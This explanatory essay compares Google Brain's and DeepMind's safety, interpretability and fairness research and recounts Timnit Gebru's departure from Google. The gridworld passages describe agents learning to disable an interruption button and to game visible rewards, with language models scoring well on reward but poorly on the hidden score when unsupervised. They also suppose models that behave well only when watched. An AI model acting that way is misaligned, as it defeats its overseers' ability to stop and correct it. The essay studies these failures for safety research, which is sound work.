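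The third area, alignment, extends the 2016 problems of side effects and reward hacking. The last, systemic safety, is about the world around the system, including the use of machine learning to find and fix software flaws. The authors emphasised long-term risks and warned that competition could push companies to take shortcuts. They compared this with Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

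So Carlini, a Brain researcher, was still helping to set the field's agenda in 2021, and that agenda covered a broader range of dangers than in 2016. But he was only one of four authors, so the paper is more evidence of his own interest in the subject than of his lab's.

### What DeepMind's safety team did

Shortly before *Concrete Problems* came out, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) how to build an agent that neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. For example, if people often stop a robot in one part of a warehouse, it may learn that it earns less reward there and start to stay away, even if they want it there.

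*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) summarises the result and explains that whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. An algorithm called Q-learning judges an action by the best next action available, whatever the agent actually does next, so it can ignore somebody overriding the agent's choice. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, judges an action by what the agent actually does next, so interruptions distort what it learns. A simple modification can sometimes fix this distortion.

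*AI Safety Gridworlds* was a set of small test environments, each a grid of at most ten by ten squares. All eight authors, including Legg, worked at DeepMind. In each environment, the agent sees its reward score, while the researchers keep a second, hidden score for how well it does what they want. If the two scores differ, an agent can look successful while behaving badly.

One environment tests whether an agent will avoid being interrupted. The agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step, and each episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route crosses a square where the agent has a 50% chance of getting stuck until the episode ends. It can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Suppose that the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour 15 (these lengths are invented). Going direct earns 40 points half the time and loses 100 the other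 half, an average of −30, while pressing the button always earns 35. An agent that only maximizes its reward will therefore press the button. The hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption, where the direct route earns 40 points and the detour 35.

Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning algorithms. Both became quite good at earning the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the reward. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm had any way to deal with the problem. Like *Concrete Problems*, the paper contributed a clear statement of what other people needed to solve.

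The environments have lasted well. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted them into text and tested language models on them. In an environment that tests whether an agent behaves differently when a supervisor is absent, GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points on the visible score but only 13 on the hidden one. Another model did very well on the interruption test, but only because it wrongly treated the interruption square as an object to collect. The models weren't told their task, which explains some of the failures, but telling one of them its goal in a different environment only partly closed the gap between its visible and hidden scores.

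DeepMind's researchers also took up Brain's ideas. Four of the eight problems in *Gridworlds* correspond to problems in *Concrete Problems*: side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. The Brain paper had suggested building a suite of toy environments to test safe exploration. *Gridworlds* omits the Brain paper's fifth problem, scalable oversight, only because it was hard to turn into a grid. Brain therefore deserves some credit for DeepMind's safety record.

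The other four problems are interruption, absent supervisors, self-modification, and friendly or hostile intentions in the environment. The first three matter most for capable agents that might escape human control. Leike and colleagues wrote that they had chosen their problems with artificial general intelligence in mind, whereas Amodei and colleagues had deliberately started from current systems. DeepMind's mission may therefore have influenced which problems its researchers studied, even where they used the same methods as Brain's.

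### Did Brain have a safety programme?

Critics often say that Brain had safety researchers but no safety programme, meaning a standing group with its own agenda that hires people to work on safety and continues when some of them leave. The author affiliations on the six papers discussed here give a rough idea of how each lab worked.

| Paper | Google authors outside DeepMind | DeepMind authors | Authors elsewhere |
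|---|---|---|---|
| *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Six well-known papers can't show how much safety research either lab did, and a fuller count would depend heavily on what counted as safety research. If it covered only accidents, as *Concrete Problems* did, it would exclude most of the papers on adversarial examples, and Brain would seem to have done little. The 2021 definition would include those papers, and Google's safety work would then date back to before it bought DeepMind.

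The criticism seems right about research on accidents. Brain's researchers wrote an excellent agenda with their managers' support, but its lead author took the follow-up work to OpenAI within weeks, and DeepMind's staff built some of the tests the agenda called for. The criticism is less fair about adversarial examples, which people at Google studied in 2013 and were still studying in 2021. That's a real research tradition, although it depended on individuals choosing the subject and began as an attempt to understand neural networks.

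DeepMind's safety work looks much more like a programme than Google Brain's. Eight people from one lab, including co-founder Shane Legg, worked together on problems they had chosen for their importance to AGI. The team also survived the serious loss of Jan Leike, first author on *Gridworlds*, who left for OpenAI in 2021. We would expect this if the founding mission mattered, although Legg was also still there to keep the work going.

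Recruitment probably widened the gap, because people who wanted to work on safety full time, with colleagues who had come for the same reason, had better places to go than Brain. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) welcomed Brain's paper as a milestone on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. By November 2017 she was working at DeepMind, where she helped build the gridworlds. Amodei had left Brain for a company that his interviewer introduced as focused on AI research and safety.

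## What did Google Brain contribute to interpretability and fairness?

Google Brain had a stronger record than DeepMind in interpretability and fairness, two fields close to safety research. Interpretability means finding out what a neural network has learned and why it gives a particular output. Fairness research is the study of how a machine learning system's errors and benefits fall on different groups of people. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers at Brain and in the wider Google Research division published methods in both fields that became standard. DeepMind also worked on both subjects, but fewer of its methods were widely adopted.

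### Feature visualisation

An image classifier contains many artificial neurons, each of which outputs a high number for some inputs and a low one for others. What a neuron responds to emerges in training rather than being chosen in advance, and feature visualisation produces a picture of it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) improved the method and applied it throughout GoogLeNet, a Google network that classifies photos.

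The researcher picks a neuron, starts with an image of random noise and uses the gradient to find which way to change each pixel to raise the neuron's activation. After changing every pixel slightly in that direction, the researcher calculates the gradient again for the new image. In its simplest form, each step replaces the image x with

x + α∇ₓa(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation and α sets the size of the step. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps for each image. This is very close to the calculation behind adversarial examples, except that an attacker changes a photo to increase the network's error, while here the researcher changes noise to excite a neuron.

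Without further constraints, adjusting an image step by step to excite a neuron produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns that excite it strongly but don't occur in real photos. Researchers can blur the image at each step, but this removes genuine edges along with the noise. Shifting, turning and rescaling the image slightly before each step also helps, because only patterns that survive these small changes build up. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels at a time and turned them by up to 5 degrees. They also reworked the calculation so that fine detail no longer had an advantage over broad shapes, which they considered their biggest technical contribution.

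An image built from noise should contain only what the neuron responds to. Searching a collection of photos for the ones that excite the neuron most would be easier, but if the neuron detects fur, most of those photos will also contain eyes and ears, and a person looking at them can't tell which feature matters.

Even so, a single image can mislead. One neuron's image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several images for the same neuron at once, penalising similarity between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mainly detected fur texture. Real photos that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

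Other neurons made less sense, such as one that responded to the faces of cats and foxes but also to the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network, and that combinations of neurons might be better. They admitted they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful combinations.

Google Research's 2017 announcement, *Feature Visualization*, described how GoogLeNet detects edges in its early layers, then textures, patterns and parts of objects. A few months later, its *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged that the earlier work had left out how the neurons connect to what the network does, and combined the visualizations with other methods to study the network's decisions.

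Brain shares the credit for its best-known interpretability work with the rest of Google Research. Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert were in Brain, but Alexander Mordvintsev, who wrote the original code and introduced the penalty for similar images, worked elsewhere in the division.

### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method that lets users choose a concept, such as stripes, and measure whether a network relies on it to recognise zebras. Users don't have to retrain the network, and the concept needn't be one of the labels it learned. With feature visualisation, people instead start with a neuron and have to work out which concept, if any, it represents.

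The user first collects photos of striped things and random photos, and runs them all through the network. At any chosen layer, each photo produces a list of activations, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the striped points and the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, towards the striped side. It's one answer to the problem Olah and colleagues had left open, because v is a meaningful combination of neurons that the user has chosen by supplying examples.

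For each photo of a zebra, the user then calculates how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of stripes. This is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for photo x, and h turns those activations into a score for "zebra". Suppose the layer has only two neurons and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one photo is (2, −1), then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so more stripiness would raise the score. If the gradient for another photo is (0.5, −1), then S = −0.5, so more stripiness would lower the score.

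The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photos, the score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of S, so a concept that matters slightly for every photo gets the same score as one that matters greatly for every photo.

Any set of pictures produces a vector, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random photos, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In one layer of a network, this check removed a spurious result that made dots look important for recognising zebras.

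The researchers tried TCAV on two widely used image classifiers. Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines. But the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race. TCAV therefore gave people a way to look for bias inside a network as well as in its output.

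Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV against a known answer. They trained networks on photos with captions written across them, some of which were wrong, and then removed the captions to measure how much each network had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. The researchers then showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. The maps led people to the right answer only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and people were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

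The researchers applied TCAV to a model that graded an eye disease caused by diabetes from 0 to 4. For mild cases, the model gave too much weight to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This was consistent with the model's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor advising the team said she would like to make the model give those aneurysms less weight.

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of and can illustrate with examples, so it would miss anything a network depends on that no user would guess.

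At least three of the paper's seven authors, Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and Justin Gilmer, worked at Brain, so it is reasonable to credit Brain with this method.

### Testing the explanations

The poor result for saliency maps was part of a larger problem. By 2018 researchers had many methods for making these maps and often judged them by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that a map should pass before anyone trusts it.

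In one test, the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and made a new map at each stage. In another version, they randomised only one layer at a time and left the others as trained. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining anything the network learned.

In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't depend on the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues gave the example of medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that stayed the same after the diagnoses were shuffled would not explain anything about the correct diagnosis.

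| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the score | Passed |
| GradCAM | Finds important regions from the last convolutional layer, one of the layers that scan the image for patterns | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Works like the gradient, but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
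| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies Guided Backprop by GradCAM | Failed |
| Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients | Multiply the image by a gradient or by an average of several | Mixed |

The mixed results show why people had been fooled. In maps of a bird photo, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, because these methods multiply the gradient by the image, which shows through whatever the gradient is. But when the researchers compared which pixels counted for and against the label, the resemblance to the original map disappeared almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

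Adebayo and colleagues also ran the photos through an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A person who expects the network to have responded to the bird will mistake highlighted edges around the bird for an explanation.

Julius Adebayo did this work during a residency at Google, and the paper lists its authors' affiliations as Google Brain and the University of California, Berkeley. Kim had co-developed SmoothGrad, one of the methods examined, so Brain's researchers were testing their own tools as well as other people's. SmoothGrad's maps did change substantially when the labels were random.

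It isn't settled whether the failed methods are unreliable. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the images and the task. Guided Backprop passed on tasks designed so that different networks should rely on different objects in the same picture. The tests are still in use, however. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the random-weights test to a new kind of image classifier and reported that its maps changed as they should.

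Interpretability research has since moved from image classifiers to language models, and much of it has moved from Google to Anthropic, which Olah helped to found. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) described an improved "lens" for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand networks fully and towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

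### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

Brain's main contribution to the theory of fairness was a pair of definitions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). Both describe what it would mean for a system that predicts something about people, such as whether they'll repay a loan, not to discriminate between groups. Moritz Hardt worked at Brain, while Eric Price and Nathan Srebro were academics.

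Two simpler definitions of fairness don't work well. The first removes race from a lender's data, but other details, such as an address, often reveal it. The second, demographic parity, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. The lender could then choose carefully in one group and approve unqualified people in the other, provided the percentages matched. Demographic parity would also rule out a perfect predictor if the groups repay at different rates.

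Hardt and colleagues compared people who turn out the same way. Let Y be 1 if a person would repay and 0 if not, let Ŷ be 1 if the lender approves the loan, and let A be the person's group. Equal opportunity requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Under equal opportunity, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds is stricter because it also requires people who would default to have the same chance in both groups. A perfect predictor satisfies both definitions.

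Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for loans. In Group 1, 800 would repay and 200 would default. In Group 2, 500 would repay and 500 would default. The lender's credit score is less accurate for Group 2. The table shows how many people the lender would approve under each of three policies. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Group 1 repayers | Group 1 defaulters | Group 2 repayers | Group 2 defaulters |
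|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 720 of 800 (90%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Equal opportunity | 720 of 800 (90%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 450 of 500 (90%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Equalised odds | 480 of 800 (60%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

The original policy is unfair to people in Group 2 who would repay, because only 60% of them get a loan, compared with 90% in Group 1. The lender can achieve equal opportunity by accepting lower scores from Group 2. This brings in 150 more people who will repay, but also 150 more who won't. The new policy still violates equalised odds, because 50% of defaulters in Group 2 get loans, compared with 30% in Group 1.

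In the last row, the lender returns to the original policy but randomly rejects a third of the successful applicants in Group 1. Both rates now match, so the policy satisfies equalised odds, but it has helped nobody in Group 2 and made Group 1 worse off. The lender could match the rates in other ways, but its decisions for every group would still be at least as inaccurate as those for the group it predicts worst.

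Hardt and colleagues measured the cost of each rule using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits only from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity earned 92.8% of the maximum, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

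"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" presents the cost to the lender as an advantage. Normally a company has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, whose members bear the consequences of its mistakes. Under equal opportunity, the company loses money when its predictions are poor, so it has a reason to collect better data. It can also apply the rule to an existing model without retraining it, by setting a separate cut-off for each group.

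This last feature is also a practical weakness. American law generally forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, so a bank could hardly use separate racial cut-offs, even though lending was the paper's main example. The definitions can also conflict with calibration, another reasonable standard. A score is calibrated if, in every group, 80% of the people given an 80% chance of repaying do repay, and likewise for other probabilities. Hardt and colleagues noted that a score can be calibrated in each group and still violate equalised odds.

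Hardt and colleagues also proved that tests based only on the statistics of scores, groups and outcomes can't always distinguish between two lenders whom most people would judge differently. One lender might use a detail that reveals race and has no other bearing on repayment, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. Another might use income, which does affect repayment but also differs between races. The researchers constructed a case in which these statistics are exactly the same for both lenders, so no test based only on them can tell the two apart.

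### Model cards

A definition of fairness is of little use to people who can't find out how a model performs. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with every trained model they release.

A model card has nine sections. It records who made the model and when, what they intended it for, and which uses are outside its scope. It lists factors that might affect performance, such as the age of the people in a photo, the camera or the lighting, and describes how the developers measured performance and on what data. It also describes the training data, or at least outlines it if the details are secret. The results come next, followed by ethical considerations and caveats.

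The most important part is the results, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report separately for each group and for combinations of groups. To explain why, they cited a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The court answered that the company hired both women and Black people, but the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people were male factory workers. Separate figures for women and for Black people would each have looked acceptable even though Black women had no chance of a job.

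One of the paper's two sample cards describes a program that detects smiles. Its judgments that a person was smiling were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The other card describes a system that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while a later version performed more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that a card published at the start might have helped the developers find this fault sooner.

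All the authors worked at Google except Deborah Raji, who listed a University of Toronto address. The paper doesn't mention Brain. Mitchell and her co-author Timnit Gebru led the Ethical AI team, so most of the credit belongs to Google Research.

Companies have adopted the name "model card" more widely than the original design. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards and found that having one had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Developers completed the sections on limitations and evaluation less often than the one on training. Google has a website of sample cards and publishes cards for its Gemini models. Other companies publish much longer "system cards". Lindsey cites the one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in which section 6.6.4.10 covers the model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. System cards contain far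 more than Mitchell and colleagues asked for, but they concentrate on dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. Error rates for different groups of people, which were central to the original proposal, have become a minor part.

Even a complete card depends on its author's honesty. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended that outsiders audit models as well.

### Internal audits

Outside auditors usually test a system after its release, when it may already have harmed people, and they seldom see the training data. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed an audit that a company can carry out on its own systems before release. They borrowed practices from aircraft makers, medical device companies and financial auditors, and described the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

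| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review and social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is building it, how, and what could go wrong | Map of the people involved and interviews with staff |
| Artifact collection | Gather the product team's records | Checklist, model cards and similar sheets for datasets |
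| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results and a chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | Plan to fix problems, full design history and final report |

Raji and colleagues followed two imaginary products through the five stages. One is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when somebody smiles. The audit finds that it might not work for autistic people or for people from cultures where smiling in photos is unusual. The company can retrain the model on more varied faces and keep the feature off until customers agree to use it. The other product helps officials decide which families to investigate for child abuse. A child may die if it misses a case, and a false alarm may break up a family, so the audit might lead the company to delay or cancel the project.

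In Raji and colleagues' framework, auditors only advise, and managers decide whether to release the product. The framework has no general rule about which systems need an audit or how close the error rates of different groups must be. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and warned that audits could become "acts of reputation management".

Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Google. The eight other authors, including Gebru and Mitchell, worked at Google, but this paper doesn't name Brain either.

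Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows the framework, because the company keeps the records. Google has said that it reviews projects against its AI Principles, but such a review can be much less thorough than the framework's five stages. The fact that Google employees helped design the framework doesn't mean the company adopted all of it.

### What DeepMind did before the merger

DeepMind's researchers also studied the insides of neural networks, and some of their results raised problems for Brain's approach. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Ari Morcos, David Barrett and colleagues deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. Neurons that responded to one class of object, such as cats, were no more important than neurons whose responses were hard to interpret. Researchers who focus on the neurons that are easiest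 to interpret may therefore be studying the wrong ones.

In January 2023, shortly before the merger, DeepMind released Tracr, a tool that turns a simple human-written program into a working transformer. Because researchers know exactly what the transformer does, they can check whether an interpretability method gives the right answer. Kim and colleagues had used captioned photos for the same purpose.

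The labs also worked together. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) looked for human ideas, such as the safety of the king, in a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself. Simple linear models could predict many of these ideas from the program's activations. Kim wrote the paper with several co-authors, including DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, which shows that Brain's research on concepts had spread to DeepMind.

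Hardt and colleagues had proved that statistics alone can't distinguish a fair use of information from an unfair one. DeepMind's most interesting work on fairness, Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), addressed this limit by using assumptions about cause to trace the different routes by which a characteristic affects a decision. For example, a university might admit fewer women because it marks them down, or because more of them apply to competitive departments. Somebody who considers only the first route unfair can ask whether a woman would have got in if the university had marked her as it would a man, with her choice of department unchanged. Equalised odds can't separate these two routes, but Chiappa's method requires people to agree on the causes first.

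Nenad Tomasev and colleagues at DeepMind raised a different problem in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021). Most fairness methods, including equalised odds, require data on which group each person belongs to. Developers rarely have records of sexual orientation or gender identity, and collecting them could put people in danger. DeepMind's researchers also wrote about the harms of language models in general.

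These few prominent papers are not a complete count, but they suggest that Brain was ahead on interpretability. By 2017 it had methods that other people could apply to their own networks, and it soon had a test that identified the bad ones. On fairness, Hardt's definitions came earlier than anything from DeepMind and had more influence, although Chiappa's work was at least as deep. The largest gap is in documentation and auditing, where DeepMind had nothing as influential as model cards, but that lead belonged to Google Research and is weak evidence about Brain.

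### Does this work count as safety research?

There is a strong case for counting interpretability as safety work. If a capable model behaves well only because it detects that it is being observed, its output won't reveal the problem, but its activations might. Lindsey says models do more and more of their reasoning without writing it down, so Anthropic's researchers now want to monitor what happens inside them. Kim and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale in 2017. They caused a network to misclassify other images as zebras and found that the pattern of TCAV scores differed from the pattern for real zebras. They suggested using such differences to detect attacks.

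Brain's researchers mostly studied image classifiers, and their examples were aprons, zebras and eye disease. They wanted to help people debug models, find prejudice and check medical software. None of the experiments by Kim and colleagues involved a system with goals of its own, although they wrote that interpretability matters for ensuring that models "reflect our values", which sounds like alignment research. A reader who thinks the main danger is a powerful system that deceives people could fairly say that Brain was working on a different problem, and that its work was useful for alignment partly by luck.

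Brain's contribution to later safety work may also be smaller than it appears. *Feature Visualization* credits the core idea to University of Montreal researchers in 2009, and academics elsewhere were making saliency maps before Brain published its best-known papers. Without Brain, others would probably have developed similar tools, perhaps a few years later. Feature visualisation was also an early step towards explaining networks completely, an ambition that the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both scaled back.

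Fairness research is harder to classify, though it makes more sense to credit Google with it as AI ethics research than as safety research. A broad definition of safety includes it, because a credit model that rejects people who would have repaid does unintended harm. But equalised odds requires a known outcome for each person and a simple decision, and it doesn't help with a system that pursues the wrong goal. Model cards and internal audits are closer to safety, because a company can use the same documents and procedures for any kind of risk.

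It seems right to count Brain's interpretability research as safety research, whatever the researchers intended, because safety teams have built on it. That weakens the case that a lab needs a founding safety mission to do such work. Brain let Olah and Kim choose their subject, and they chose interpretability. Brain's interpretability research also survived departures better than its research on accidents did. After Olah left, Kim and her colleagues worked with partners at DeepMind to look for chess concepts in AlphaZero.

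## How did Google part with the leaders of its Ethical AI team?

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Google team behind model cards. Gebru lost her job on 2 December 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, accusing her of taking confidential documents.

Jeff Dean and Megan Kacholia, the executives who rejected Gebru's paper, ran Google Research, the division that contained Brain. Gebru said the affair horrified her manager, Samy Bengio, a senior Brain researcher. But Dean had co-founded Brain and led it for years, so it's hard to separate the company's decisions from the lab's.

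### The team before the dispute

Mitchell joined Google in 2016 and formed a small ethics research group in late 2017. Gebru was then at Microsoft, where she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT were about to publish evidence that face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and others was nearly perfect for white men but very inaccurate for Black women. Dean and Bengio met her that December at a workshop run by Black in AI, a group she had co-founded, and suggested she join Google. She started in September 2018 as co-leader of Mitchell's team.

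Gebru and Dean had started from similar views. After a conference in 2016, she wrote on Facebook, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world", and said she worried instead about arrogance and insularity among AI researchers. Dean had said much the same on Reddit that August.

The team had about a dozen members and some influence, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a long reconstruction for Wired. It got Gmail's engineers to stop suggested replies from assuming that an engineer was a man. It also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for approved media customers, while Amazon and Microsoft sold theirs for almost any purpose. Google gave up possible revenue by doing so, which makes the decision better evidence of commitment than published papers.

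Gebru and Mitchell also fought with management over the treatment of women and Black staff. In one case, Gebru and a colleague warned Dean that another researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. When the man's lawyers later accused the two women of defamation, Google's lawyers advised the women to hire their own lawyers. Google told Bloomberg that it had begun investigating the man as soon as it received reports about him. Some colleagues found Gebru hard to work with. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", citing a heated argument on a mailing list in the summer of 2020. After somebody praised a new text-generating system, Gebru warned that such systems could produce racist and sexist language, then called out the others for ignoring her.

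Some managers may already have wanted Gebru to leave before she wrote about language models. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Bengio had protected her and got into trouble for it.

### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models without inviting anyone from their team. That month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of these models. Bender hadn't, and they decided to write a paper together.

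Seven people worked on the paper, according to Bender's lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022): Bender herself, Gebru, Mitchell, Angelina McMillan-Major, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Bender and McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington, and the other five worked for Google. The paper's title compared a language model to a parrot because the model repeats patterns in language without reference to what they mean.

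The paper brought together earlier research on four kinds of risk and contained no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised these risks from a draft.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first cited a 2019 estimate that training one language model, along with an automated search for the best network design, would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars over their lifetimes. The same study estimated that a single training run of BERT, Google's own language model, emitted about 1,400 pounds, close to one passenger's round trip between New York and San Francisco. The paper argued that rich organisations get most of the benefit from large models, while climate change does most harm to poor communities.

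Their argument about data was closer to the team's earlier work. Engineers collect as much text as they can from the internet, including racist and sexist text, and end up with too much to check. Some of the harm is subtle. Movements such as Me Too try to change how people talk, but a model trained mostly on older text will keep using the old vocabulary. It will also neglect the language of people who write little online. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concluded that relying on datasets too large to document was "inherently risky", applying the principle behind model cards to training data.

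"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that language models were drawing effort away from research on systems that might really understand language, or that could do well with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. This argument looks weaker now, because making models larger turned out to be extremely productive.

Finally, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that fluent text can fool people. Somebody could use a model to produce misinformation about an election, and a reader may trust a fluent translation that is wrong. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and the police arrested him.

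In the published version, Bender and colleagues recommended choosing and documenting data carefully instead of taking everything on the web. They also wanted developers to ask whether a model would serve their research goals and the people it would affect before building it. Few specialists found this shocking. Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring, and an academic who read the submitted version called it "middle of the road". DeepMind's researchers covered many of the same harms at greater length a year later.

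### The order to withdraw it

Gebru submitted the paper for Google's internal review on 7 October 2020, and Google approved it a day later. The authors then sent it to FAccT, the leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

Gebru had been open about the project. She had told Google's communications department about it and mentioned it to Marian Croak, an engineering executive on an internal panel that reviewed sensitive technology, and Croak asked for a copy. In October, Dean gave Gebru a glowing annual review and encouraged her to work on making language software consistent with Google's AI Principles. When she told him about the draft, he replied that he would "definitely learn from reading it".

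On Thursday 19 November, a video meeting with Kacholia appeared in Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it began. Kacholia was vice-president of engineering at Google Research and Bengio's manager. She told Gebru to withdraw the paper, or to remove her name and those of her Google colleagues, by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. As Gebru remembers it, Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why.

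Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed faults and told him to read it to Gebru without sending her a copy. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's notes, the document contained no specific suggestions for changes. Its objections were that the paper treated some subjects "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had designed all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply in which she asked how she could revise the paper. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia answered by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off it.

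Gebru sent two emails the next day. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave Google after she had time to prepare her team.

The other email went to Google Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list. Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference". She wrote that managers had no incentive to improve, pointing out that Bengio had hired 39% women and the organisation only about 14%. She described the order to retract her paper as silencing, and suggested looking for ways to put outside pressure on Google.

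Kacholia replied on the evening of 2 December that Google would not meet the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru was on holiday in Texas and had already lost access to her work account. She found out when a member of her team messaged to ask whether she had resigned.

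### Did Gebru resign?

Dean told staff the next morning that Google accepted and respected Gebru's decision to resign. According to Columbia Journalism Review, her superiors had taken her conditions for staying as a resignation.

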